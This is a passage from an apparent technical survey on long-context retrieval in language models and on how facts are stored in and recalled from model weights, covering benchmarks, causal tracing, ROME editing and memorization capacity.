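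A model that can recite a problem may still fail to retrieve it when told to solve it, because the instructions to recite and to solve produce different queries. Du and colleagues propose a remedy that would help whether or not the model fails to retrieve the problem. They have the model recite the relevant passages, then put the recitation and the question into a new, short prompt. This improved GPT-4o's results on RULER by up to 4%.

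For lookup, then, competition is the better-supported explanation. Whether length by itself hurts reasoning is still open.

### Evidence in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that the language models of the time also had trouble using information from the middle of a long prompt. Du and colleagues therefore placed their facts at the beginning, where they are easiest to retrieve. They also tried putting the facts immediately before the question and saw a similar drop in accuracy as the prompt grew, so position was not the main cause of the decline they measured.

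The river experiment placed the evidence at random depths, and attention remained the better predictor at each depth. This suggests that a bad position does harm by reducing the attention the evidence gets. Similarly, the binding experiments described earlier found that the signal marking an item's place in a list is least reliable in the middle. Nobody has shown that this weakness and the effect of the evidence's position have the same cause.

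### Lookup is nearly solved, until there are look-alikes

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On its recall tasks, which are needle searches and lookups in long lists of keys and values, the commercial models scored nearly perfectly at 512,000 tokens. Many entries in these lists have the same format but different keys, and competitors of this kind hardly mattered in Liu's experiment either.

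Other tasks are much harder for the same models. These are the scores of Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, in its instruction-tuned version:

| Task | 8K tokens | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| MRCR, four needles | 91.1 | 71.7 | 62.8 |
| GraphWalks | 75.1 | 76.7 | 42.7 |

In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the context is a long conversation in which a user asks for many poems, essays and other texts. Several of the requests match, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. This is still lookup, but the context also contains similar replies that the model could confuse with the right one. In GraphWalks, the context is a long list of connections between nodes, and the model has to find the nodes reachable from a starting point or the nodes that lead to a given node.

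Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, use a version of MRCR with eight needles as one of nine tests, which they gave to 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. They summarize each test as the average height of the curve of score against length:

AUC = Σ (ℓ_{i+1} − ℓ_i) · (s_i + s_{i+1})/2 ÷ (ℓ_n − ℓ_0)

where s_i is the score at length ℓ_i. As each length is double the one before, the stretch from 512,000 to 1 million tokens makes up about half of the final figure.

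On the eight-needle test, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 up to 128,000 tokens but 49.7 up to 1 million, which implies an average of about 45 beyond 128,000. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3. Scores also dropped sharply for finding relevant passages in a large collection of distracting ones. But both models still averaged about 98 up to 1 million tokens when classifying new examples after reading a long list of labeled ones, where many passages point to the same answer.

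Overall scores, which combine all nine tests, fell by 24.3% on average when Huang and colleagues extended the range from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 the most, 60.5%. Part of the drop comes from truncation. When a prompt was longer than a model's context window, the test software cut out the middle, which may have removed the answer the model was meant to find. Truncation could easily explain why GLM-4.7's overall score dropped from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000.

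Near-misses in the context can lower accuracy even when its length doesn't change. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and three open models to find five consecutive words that were in alphabetical order in lists of random words about 128,000 tokens long. Accuracy fell when the list also contained eight runs that were each in order except for one swapped pair.

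In a related task, models had to find all runs of words that met certain conditions, instead of any one of them. Each list contained exactly one such run, so the right answer was the same either way. Most models still did much worse when asked for all of them, presumably because they had to rule out the rest of the list, though Opus 4.6 did better.

### When no passage contains the answer

Some questions can't be answered from a single passage. To say how many contracts in a file expire in May, a model has to find every relevant contract and count them. The relevant passages then compete for each head's attention. A head that treats ten of them alike can give each at most 10% of its attention, and its output, a weighted average, does not directly contain their number.

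Roig (2026), of Kamiwaza AI, compared this kind of aggregation with ordinary lookup in 35 open models in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* Roig used templates to generate documents from a database of invented facts, so every question had a known answer. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B correctly answered 92.9% of questions about a single document and 93.1% of aggregation questions. At 200,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 81.7% on single-document questions and 60.7% on aggregation questions.

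State tracking is even harder, because the answer may not appear anywhere in the text. One of the LEAPS tasks describes balls under cups on 100 tables and then lists random swaps. If a ball starts under cup 2, and cups 2 and 4 are swapped, then cups 4 and 1, the ball ends up under cup 1. The model has to find the swaps for the right table and apply them in order, and missing one can make the answer wrong. Even a model that handled 99.9% of relevant swaps correctly would apply 1,000 of them without an error only 37% of the time.

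To compare tasks with different scales, Yen and colleagues express each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the mean of all models and lengths. As length increased from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the average over six state-tracking tasks fell from 2.07 to 1.28 for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2.04 to 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 2.04 to 0.52 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 128,000 tokens, simple guessing strategies scored −0.40 and Gemma-4-31B scored −0.46, despite its 99.1% on recall. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models often did no better than guessing when they had to track cups, piles of coins or orders in a market.

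The LEAPS collection also includes pattern-learning tasks, such as predicting a chess player's next move from earlier games. A longer context should help with these tasks because it contains more examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose slightly, from 1.51 to 1.60, as the context grew to 64,000 tokens, but fell to 1.17 by 128,000.

These results show what models can do by reading alone. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tracking tasks with code, and an agent that could write a ten-line program would have little trouble tracking the cups. They also limited the models' written reasoning to about 16,000 tokens. One Qwen model reached the limit while still listing swaps, at number 817. Raising the limit to 32,000 brought little improvement in the models they tried.

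It is unclear how much explicit reasoning helps with long contexts in general. LEAPS compared versions of the same model under a fixed limit, and some reasoning models did worse than the base models they came from, by up to one standard deviation. ATLAS compared different models under their makers' recommended settings, and the performance of reasoning models fell less than that of others as the context grew. Because the comparisons differ, the two findings don't contradict each other.

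Newer models are better at chained lookups. The website Agentpedia lists GraphWalks results from Anthropic's own documentation, scored by F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong nodes. When Claude Mythos 5 had to follow connections outward from a starting node, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for Opus 4.8. Following a chain was still harder for Mythos 5 than collecting matching entries, a task it had nearly solved even at 1 million tokens, where it scored 97.5 at listing the nodes that point to a given one.

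### Questions about things that are not there

A model that can't find a fact may invent one instead of saying so. Roig also asked models about people and things that appeared in none of the documents, and about details that particular documents left out. At 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, made up an answer 1.2% of the time, and the median model did so about 25% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested did so at least 10% of the time.

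Being good at lookup did not stop models from inventing answers. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer in the text. Attention may contribute to this, since its weights add up to 1 whether or not anything matches the query. Models can place unneeded attention on the first tokens of the text (an attention sink), but later layers still have to detect that nothing matched. Roig did not look inside the models to test this explanation. The rate of invention depended more on the model's family than on its size, which suggests that training is a large factor.

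Models can also invent answers much more often as the context grows. GLM 4.6 made up answers to 7% of these questions at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 72% at 200,000, a length it officially supports.

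## How is a fact stored in the weights and recalled?

Studies from 2026 suggest that a fact rarely has one location in a model's weights. They also support parts of what was the standard explanation of recall for several years, that an MLP layer holds the fact and attention heads carry it to where the model uses it.

### An MLP layer as a memory

In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each neuron in an MLP layer works like one entry in a lookup table. Without its last bias term, the MLP formula given earlier is the same as a sum over neurons:

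MLP(h) = Σ_i σ(k_i · h + b_i) v_i

The key k_i is a row of W₁, and the value v_i is the matching column of W₂. The better the residual vector h matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the residual stream. The terms come from attention, but here the keys and values are fixed weights, and no softmax makes the neurons' activations sum to 1. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, or about 459,000 in total.

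Some made-up numbers show how a neuron could help complete "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball", Beckmann's earlier example. Suppose the residual stream has perpendicular directions for "Michael" and "Jordan". One neuron's key is the sum of the two directions, its bias is −1.5, and σ turns negative numbers into zero.

1. An attention head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so h now contains both directions, each with strength 1.
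2. The match between h and the key is 2. Adding the bias leaves an activation of 0.5.
3. The neuron's value is 4 times the direction for basketball plus 2 times the direction for the Chicago Bulls. Multiplied by 0.5, this adds 2 units of "basketball" and 1 unit of "Chicago Bulls" to the residual stream.

For Michael Jackson or the country of Jordan, only one of the two directions is present, so the match is 1, the bias lowers it to −0.5, and the neuron adds nothing.

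In this simple case, a single weight links Jordan to basketball, but when a feature is spread across several neurons, the matrices can still map one direction to another. Beckmann also points out that any matrix multiplication can be described as either retrieving stored vectors or combining inputs into a new pattern. So the formula alone can't show that an MLP is a memory.

Geva and colleagues picked ten random neurons from each layer of a trained 16-layer model and had people read the 25 pieces of text that activated each neuron most. The readers found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, mostly shared wording in the lower layers and shared topics in the upper ones. In the upper layers, the values also tended to favor words that came next in those texts. These results fit the idea of a memory, but they don't show that the model needs a particular neuron to recall a particular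 fact.

Newer models such as Llama 3.1 compute a neuron's activation as the product of two matches, one of which acts as a gate. The product can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its value. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that does this. It adds "John" when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron did not mention John, so someone who studied only its key would have missed what the two cases have in common.

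### Causal tracing and ROME

If MLP layers store facts, researchers should be able to find the layer that holds a given fact and change the fact there. Meng and colleagues tried both in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find the layer, they ran causal tracing, the noise-and-restore form of activation patching described earlier, on about 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came through the MLP layers.

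This identifies a region of the model less precisely than the single layer number suggests, because the activation at layer 15 contains everything the lower layers have added. And when Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs, they restored those of ten neighboring layers at a time.

They then built an editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes W₂ in one of these layers. Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle to Paris. Let k* be the vector of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. Gradient descent finds a vector v* which, as the layer's output at that position, makes the model answer "Paris". ROME then changes the matrix to

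W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C records how neuron activations usually vary together, estimated from a large sample of text. Multiplying W′ by k* cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v*, so the Space Needle now produces the new output. For another subject with activations k, the change is proportional to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small if the two subjects activate different neurons. The edit worked on nearly every test fact and usually carried over to rephrased prompts.

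A successful edit doesn't show that the old fact was in the edited layer, because the formula doesn't require Wk* to have contained Seattle. ROME picks v* for its effect on the rest of the model, so a strong enough vector can override what other layers contribute about the Space Needle, and those layers may still hold the original fact. An edit might work in any layer whose output can still affect the answer.

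*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this by comparing how strongly each layer stood out in causal tracing with how well editing that layer worked. For a given fact, the tracing result was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. A successful edit shows that a layer can influence the answer, but that influence may have little to do with where the fact is stored.

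### Three steps, or a sum

A fuller account of recall has to include what happens at other positions in the prompt. Geva and colleagues gave one in 2023, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the steps are:

1. Enrichment: early attention layers gather the name at its last token, "Needle", and MLP layers add many associated attributes there, such as Seattle, tower and tourism.
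2. Passing on the relation: attention carries "is in the city of" to the last position.
3. Extraction: attention heads at the last position use the relation to pick out the matching attribute, Seattle, from the enriched subject.

The researchers tested how information flows by blocking attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention from the last position to the relation impaired recall in earlier layers than blocking its attention to the subject, which fits the order of steps 2 and 3. Canceling early MLP outputs at the subject reduced the number of relevant attributes they could decode there.

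In step 3, some components depend on only the subject or only the relation, so the step isn't simply a lookup with the relation as the search term. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads raised the logits of things connected with the Colosseum, whatever the relation. Others raised the logits of countries, whatever the subject, and still others depended on both. MLP layers at the last position also raised the logits of countries.

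Adding the contributions of the subject and the relation is enough to pick out the answer. For example, if the subject adds 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "France", then "Italy" has 6 and the others have 3. If these were the only candidates, the softmax would give "Italy" a probability of 91%. Neither component has to retrieve the complete fact. The additive account is compatible with the three steps, but it implies that extraction is less selective than a search.

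Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, separated the information about which fact the question requests from the fact itself. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B which continent a country is in, then compared the activation at the end of the question for pairs such as Kenya and China. From the difference between the two activations they removed the part that represented the continents, leaving a direction r that should indicate only which country the question named. They then changed the activation h to

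h′ = h − 2αr

where α is how far h lies along r from the midpoint between the two questions. The change moves a question about Kenya to China's side along r, without directly inserting "Asia". They tested it on 24 pairs of countries and compared it with random changes of the same size.

In Qwen, the direction had already grown stronger by the layers where changing it began to affect the continent information in later layers. This effect began while the continent information was still forming, which suggests that the request helps direct recall. The pattern was less clear in Gemma, where the stages partly overlapped, and in Llama, where Wei and colleagues found no sustained range of layers in which the request had this effect.

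They also measured how much the answer depended on the request and on the continent information at each layer, this time with prompts that named two countries. In later layers, the answer depended less on a general signal for "first country" or "second country" but still depended on the continent information. The specific Kenya-or-China direction also still affected Qwen's answer in late layers, so the model doesn't simply discard the question once it has recalled the fact.

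### More than one route to a fact

The weights supply most of the missing information during enrichment, so it matters how many layers this step needs. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) measured this with 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Both models recalled all of their facts correctly before any intervention.

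One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". The experiment had two parts:

1. They copied Merkel's activations at one layer into every later layer, so that the later layers could no longer add anything at her name. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" marks the end of the necessary processing.
2. They then looked for a smaller set of layers that was enough. They sent Merkel's representation through the chosen layers only, and gave the skipped layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If a skipped layer mattered, the answer would be likely to change to "English".

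A search that skipped as many layers as possible at each step found a route from which no layer could be removed without making the answer wrong. The search was also continued into deeper layers to look for a second route.

| Average over facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where the first route ends | 4.6 of 32 | 8.0 of 36 |
| Length of the first route, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
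| First routes that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different second route | 80% | 83% |
| Layer where the second route ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Length of the second route | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The evidence for redundancy is strong. Most facts had a second route, and in about a third of cases, the start of one route also worked with the end of the other. The search was greedy and looked for only two routes, so it may have missed others. The claim that routes are "non-contiguous" fits Qwen much better than Llama, where two-thirds of the first routes used every layer up to the route's last layer.

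It is also unclear how much the second routes matter in normal use. They appear when an experimenter forces the model to skip layers, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model might not use them otherwise. When they replaced the Bill Gates activations with a less disruptive filler, the first routes barely changed, but the second routes ended three to four layers deeper.

A layer can also be necessary for recall without storing any part of the fact. It may prepare the representation for a later lookup or convert the result into a form that other positions can read. The routes therefore show that recall is distributed, but not how storage is divided among their layers.

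Later tokens also often seem to need information from the subject's earlier layers, as well as the final representation that enrichment produces. When Hochman and colleagues kept only the final representation from the first route and replaced all earlier ones with Bill Gates's, Llama lost the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%.

### Many neurons, but readable ones

If several routes lead to the same fact, switching off one neuron should rarely remove it. Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic and its Fellows program, November 2026) switched neurons off and checked whether the model still got a fact right. They usually had to change many neurons to make it fail.

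This is consistent with ROME, which can change an answer by editing one matrix. ROME adds a strong new answer that only has to outscore the old one, and its update can alter weights belonging to every neuron in the layer. Removing a fact is harder than replacing it, partly because it requires disabling every route that still leads to the old answer.

Shone and Dunlap found that, despite this spread, the neurons involved in a fact generally represented concepts related to it. Researchers had often assumed that the spread would make individual neurons unreadable. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

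A neuron can respond to unrelated texts on different occasions and still contribute one clear concept each time, as the John neuron does, so that last figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The study suggests that a fact is more like a set of overlapping clues than a single record. An investigator may be able to read many of them without being able to list them all.

A larger survey of neurons points to the same conclusion, though it wasn't about facts in particular. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert MLP layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, choosing them afresh each time the model ran. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so a small share of the neurons accounts for most of these layers' contribution to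 predicting any given token.

The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, then gave the descriptions to another model. That model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the activating passages were compared with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's activations from its description and put them back into the original model. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, and some neurons had several meanings. One that usually responded to Colorado occasionally responded to tornadoes.

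### Different weights for different questions

A database returns the same record for "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?" In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether a language model does something similar. They first tracked 230 facts across 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during training. The facts were about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. Each appeared in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

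If all formats use the same stored fact, learning it for one should make it available to every other format the model can already handle. In symbols, for fact f and task t:

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other tasks), E(t))

The left side is the first saved version that reliably gives the fact in that format. The right side has the first version that gives it in any other format and the first that is competent at the format in general. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and format, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model.

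Some of these failures may have occurred because the model was still weak at the format in general. Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as competent at a format once it reliably gave a quarter of the facts in that format, so it could still be quite bad at multiple choice when they expected a fact to appear there. But the pattern persisted with more training. In the finished 7-billion-parameter model, 23% of the variance in the log-probability of correct answers came from particular combinations of fact and format, rather than from the separate effects of each. If there were only separate effects, a hard fact would be harder by the same amount in every format.

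They then looked for the weights responsible in four OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models. For each fact and format, an optimization procedure searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads that met three conditions:

- Switching the set off should spoil the answer.
- Restoring its activations should bring the answer back after placeholder tokens had replaced the subject's name in the prompt.
- Neither change should affect other facts in that format, or the same fact in other formats.

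For questions about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the chosen set of components lowered accuracy in the target format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same format. When the name was hidden, restoring the set's activations recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. These tests used different wordings from those used to choose the components.

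The result shows that a model can lose a fact for one type of question and keep it for others. It is weaker evidence that the model stores separate copies of the fact, because the procedure was designed to find sets that affect one format and spare the rest. In a model with many routes to each answer, such sets could exist even if the formats normally share many components. The sets could also contain the links between a fact and a format instead of the fact itself. Elhelo and colleagues found more overlap for multiple-choice and similar questions, where the model picks an answer instead of producing one. Facts that a model first learned to produce usually became available for picking too, but the reverse was less common.

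Either way, people who edit a model or test what it knows may find that it no longer gives a fact in answer to an open question but still gets it right on a true-or-false test.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

The best-known case of a stored fact that a model can't use is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

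The key-value picture offers a plausible reason. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" strengthens a key for Cruise that leads to a value for Pfeiffer. Answering the reverse question requires a key for Pfeiffer that leads to Cruise. Training on that sentence does little to create one, because the model never has to predict Cruise from Pfeiffer.

Scores on celebrities don't reliably show whether newer models still have this problem, because a model trained on more text is more likely to have seen a fact in both orders. The tests with invented facts are more reliable, and they suggest that the problem comes from how models learn, which more training data of the same kind would not change. How often current models fail on real people is uncertain. The curse doesn't apply to statements in the context window, where attention can find the sentence from either name, so giving the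 model a search tool usually avoids the problem.

Two-hop questions require a model to recall one fact to find another. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, does this without writing out the intermediate step. They trained a more readable substitute for its MLP layers, with 30 million features in place of neurons, and traced how the features influenced one another. They then tested the results by changing groups of features in the original model.

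Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California instead made the model answer "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active.

Two-hop questions are hard because the model has to do the lookups in order. It can only look up the capital of Texas in layers above the one where it identified Texas. If the model normally finishes looking up facts about a subject by layer 5 or 8, as Hochman and colleagues found for single facts, then identifying Texas in the middle layers may be too late to look up its capital. Biran and colleagues supported this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) by putting activations from a later layer back into an earlier one,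 which corrected many answers the models had got wrong.

Models have improved at answering two-hop questions without written reasoning. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60% of a set of these questions correctly, while the original GPT-4 answered about 10%. Models could be expected to know the facts from training, so some pairs may have appeared together in the training data. When Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3 on invented facts in 2024, the models learned each fact but couldn't combine two of them from separate documents unless they wrote out the intermediate step.

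Writing "Texas" helps because the word becomes part of the context. Its vector starts again at the lowest layer and passes through every MLP, including those where lookup normally happens. Most leading models now write out reasoning before they answer hard questions, so they rarely have to make both hops at once.

Written reasoning can also help a model recall a single fact. When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the components they had found for a fact in one format, letting the model reason before answering recovered most of the lost performance. Switching off the components for other formats instead hurt answers with reasoning more than direct answers. This suggests that restating a question lets the model reach the fact through components that the original wording would not have used. A model that fails to answer immediately may therefore still store the fact, and newer models that reason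 by default will retrieve more of what they store than their immediate answers would indicate.

### How a model registers that it knows a name

A model also needs a way to avoid answering when it has no fact to recall. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays. The model's answer for Batkin was pickleball when it was continuing a text, but when it was answering as an assistant, its reply was an apology for having no record of such a person.

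The researchers traced the apology to a group of features they called "can't answer". Features that respond to any conversation between a person and the assistant activate this group, so the model declines by default. A second group, which responds to unfamiliar names, strengthens the "can't answer" group. When the name is Michael Jordan, features for a known person and a known answer suppress both groups, and the model outputs "basketball". Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found features for known and unknown entities in other models, and these similarly affected whether the model answered.

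Changing the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly had the predicted effects. Activating the known-answer features made the model invent a sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make it decline to answer about Jordan. The changes also had to be large relative to the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they studied only one model.

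The circuit can fail when the model recognizes a person but doesn't know the fact in question. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several of the known-person and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the features for declining. Once the model had begun to answer, a famous deep learning paper was a plausible guess. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to name a paper.

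## How much information can the weights hold?

Every model has gaps like the one about Karpathy's papers, partly because a fixed number of weights can hold only a limited amount of information. Most experiments put the limit at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, although each parameter usually takes up 16 or 32 bits of memory.

### Counting in bits

A language model can compress text. If it assigns a text probability p, a standard coding method can encode that text in about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits. To measure how much a model stores, researchers train it on data whose information content they know, then count how many fewer bits the data takes to encode after training.

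Random tokens make the count simple. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used strings of 64 random tokens from a list of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704, and no string helps to predict another. If a trained model gives each correct token a probability of one half, it needs only 64 bits for the string and must have stored the other 640. The memorized bits of a string x are

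m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

As the training set grows, the total of m(x) rises until the model can store no more. In one test, a model with 197,000 trainable weights stored 620,000 bits from a training set of 1.4 million bits, and only 653,000 from a set of 5.8 million. For strings outside the training set, the saving was less than a quarter of a bit per string.

Morris and colleagues introduced the method in *How much can language models memorize?* (2025). They trained hundreds of GPT-style models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. On random strings, they measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters.

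Ordinary text is harder to measure, because a model can shorten the description of an English sentence just by learning English. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish generalization, which is information about the process that produced the data, from unintended memorization, which is information about the particular dataset. To separate them, they use a reference model that stands for general knowledge:

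unintended memorization(x) = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, model)

H is the length, in bits, of the shortest description. If the reference model needs 100 bits to describe a sentence, and adding the trained model reduces this to 60, then 40 bits are unintended memorization. The result depends on the reference model, since a weak one makes ordinary knowledge of English look like memorization.

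The models memorized individual examples when trained on small amounts of text. Once the text exceeded what they could hold, unintended memorization fell and they began to generalize, presumably because learning a pattern shared by many texts saves more bits than memorizing the details of any one of them.

### Facts and repetition

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts instead of strings. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A university chosen from a list of 300 carries 8.2 bits, and a whole biography carries 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They counted only the names and facts, not standard phrases such as "was born on".

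For 10 million people, the names add about 4 bits each, which brings the total to 516 million bits. Models learned nearly everything when they had at least one parameter per 1.8 bits, so about 290 million parameters would be enough.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached 2 bits of stored information per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the most any model stored was about 1 bit per parameter. Even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits after 1,000 exposures, so attention weights can store facts too.

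An exposure is any statement of the fact, in any wording. Rewording a biography each time worked slightly better than repeating it, because a model trained on fixed wording uses some of its capacity to store that wording. Rewording also made the facts easier to use. Allen-Zhu and Li found earlier that models trained on a single version of a biography could memorize it word for word and still be almost unable to answer questions about it.

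Other training text uses up capacity that could hold useful facts. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact was seen 100 times in training, but by a factor of only 1.3 if each was seen 1,000 times. Putting a marker in front of the useful texts, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2.

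### Why the estimates differ

The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits measure different things. The biography estimate leaves out what the model stores about wording, and the model has to connect each fact to a name. The random-string estimate counts everything the model learns about the data. Training length also affects the estimates. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps, and Tan and colleagues measured 14% to 34% less stored information after 16,000 steps than after 256,000.

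Longer training alone doesn't seem to raise the capacity for facts to 3.6 bits. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly. Each fact was three tokens, such as "Paris, capital_of, France", and the model could see it up to 40,000 times. The required width, which is how many numbers represent each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts and reached 19 for 49,920 facts.

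The model seems to store far more than 2 bits per parameter because the usual count leaves out the embedding table. Every entity had its own token, so the table grew with the dataset and ended up with 99% of the parameters. The 49,920 facts carry about 700,000 bits, and the whole model has about 321,000 parameters, which gives 2.2 bits per parameter. With the table included, the six largest datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result. Real models have a fixed vocabulary, so they can't add a table row for each new entity.

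Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers. They trained the models on short equations with random answers and counted only the information in the answers, about 7 bits per example. The models also had to tell thousands of very similar equations apart, which may use capacity that this count leaves out.

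Their results also suggest why repetition matters so much. If f is the share of a model's capacity that the data takes up, the number of passes needed to memorize it was roughly

12 × e^(11.1 f)

Filling a tenth of the capacity therefore takes about 37 passes, and filling half takes about 3,100. The formula fits the small models tested until they are about half full, but it may not hold for large ones.

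Capacity also depends on which weights the training changes. Many developers fine-tune a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two narrow trainable matrices, called an adapter. In Tan and colleagues' small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. An adapter on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one on the attention layers stored 2.03, though each had about 37,000 parameters.

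People often share adapters as separate files, and an adapter's capacity limits how much private training data it can reveal. A 1.15-million-parameter adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.0 bits per parameter, or about 290 kilobytes in total, and the amount was still rising when training stopped.

The training method affects how much of that space private data takes up. When Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in the training data, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secrets' bits. A form of reinforcement learning stored none, because it rewards only answers that the model produces, and the model rarely or never produced the secrets.

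### How an MLP can store facts this densely

Storing each fact in its own neuron would waste most of this capacity. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, which at 2 bits each could hold about 500 of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a formula for an MLP that spreads its facts over all neurons and needs no training:

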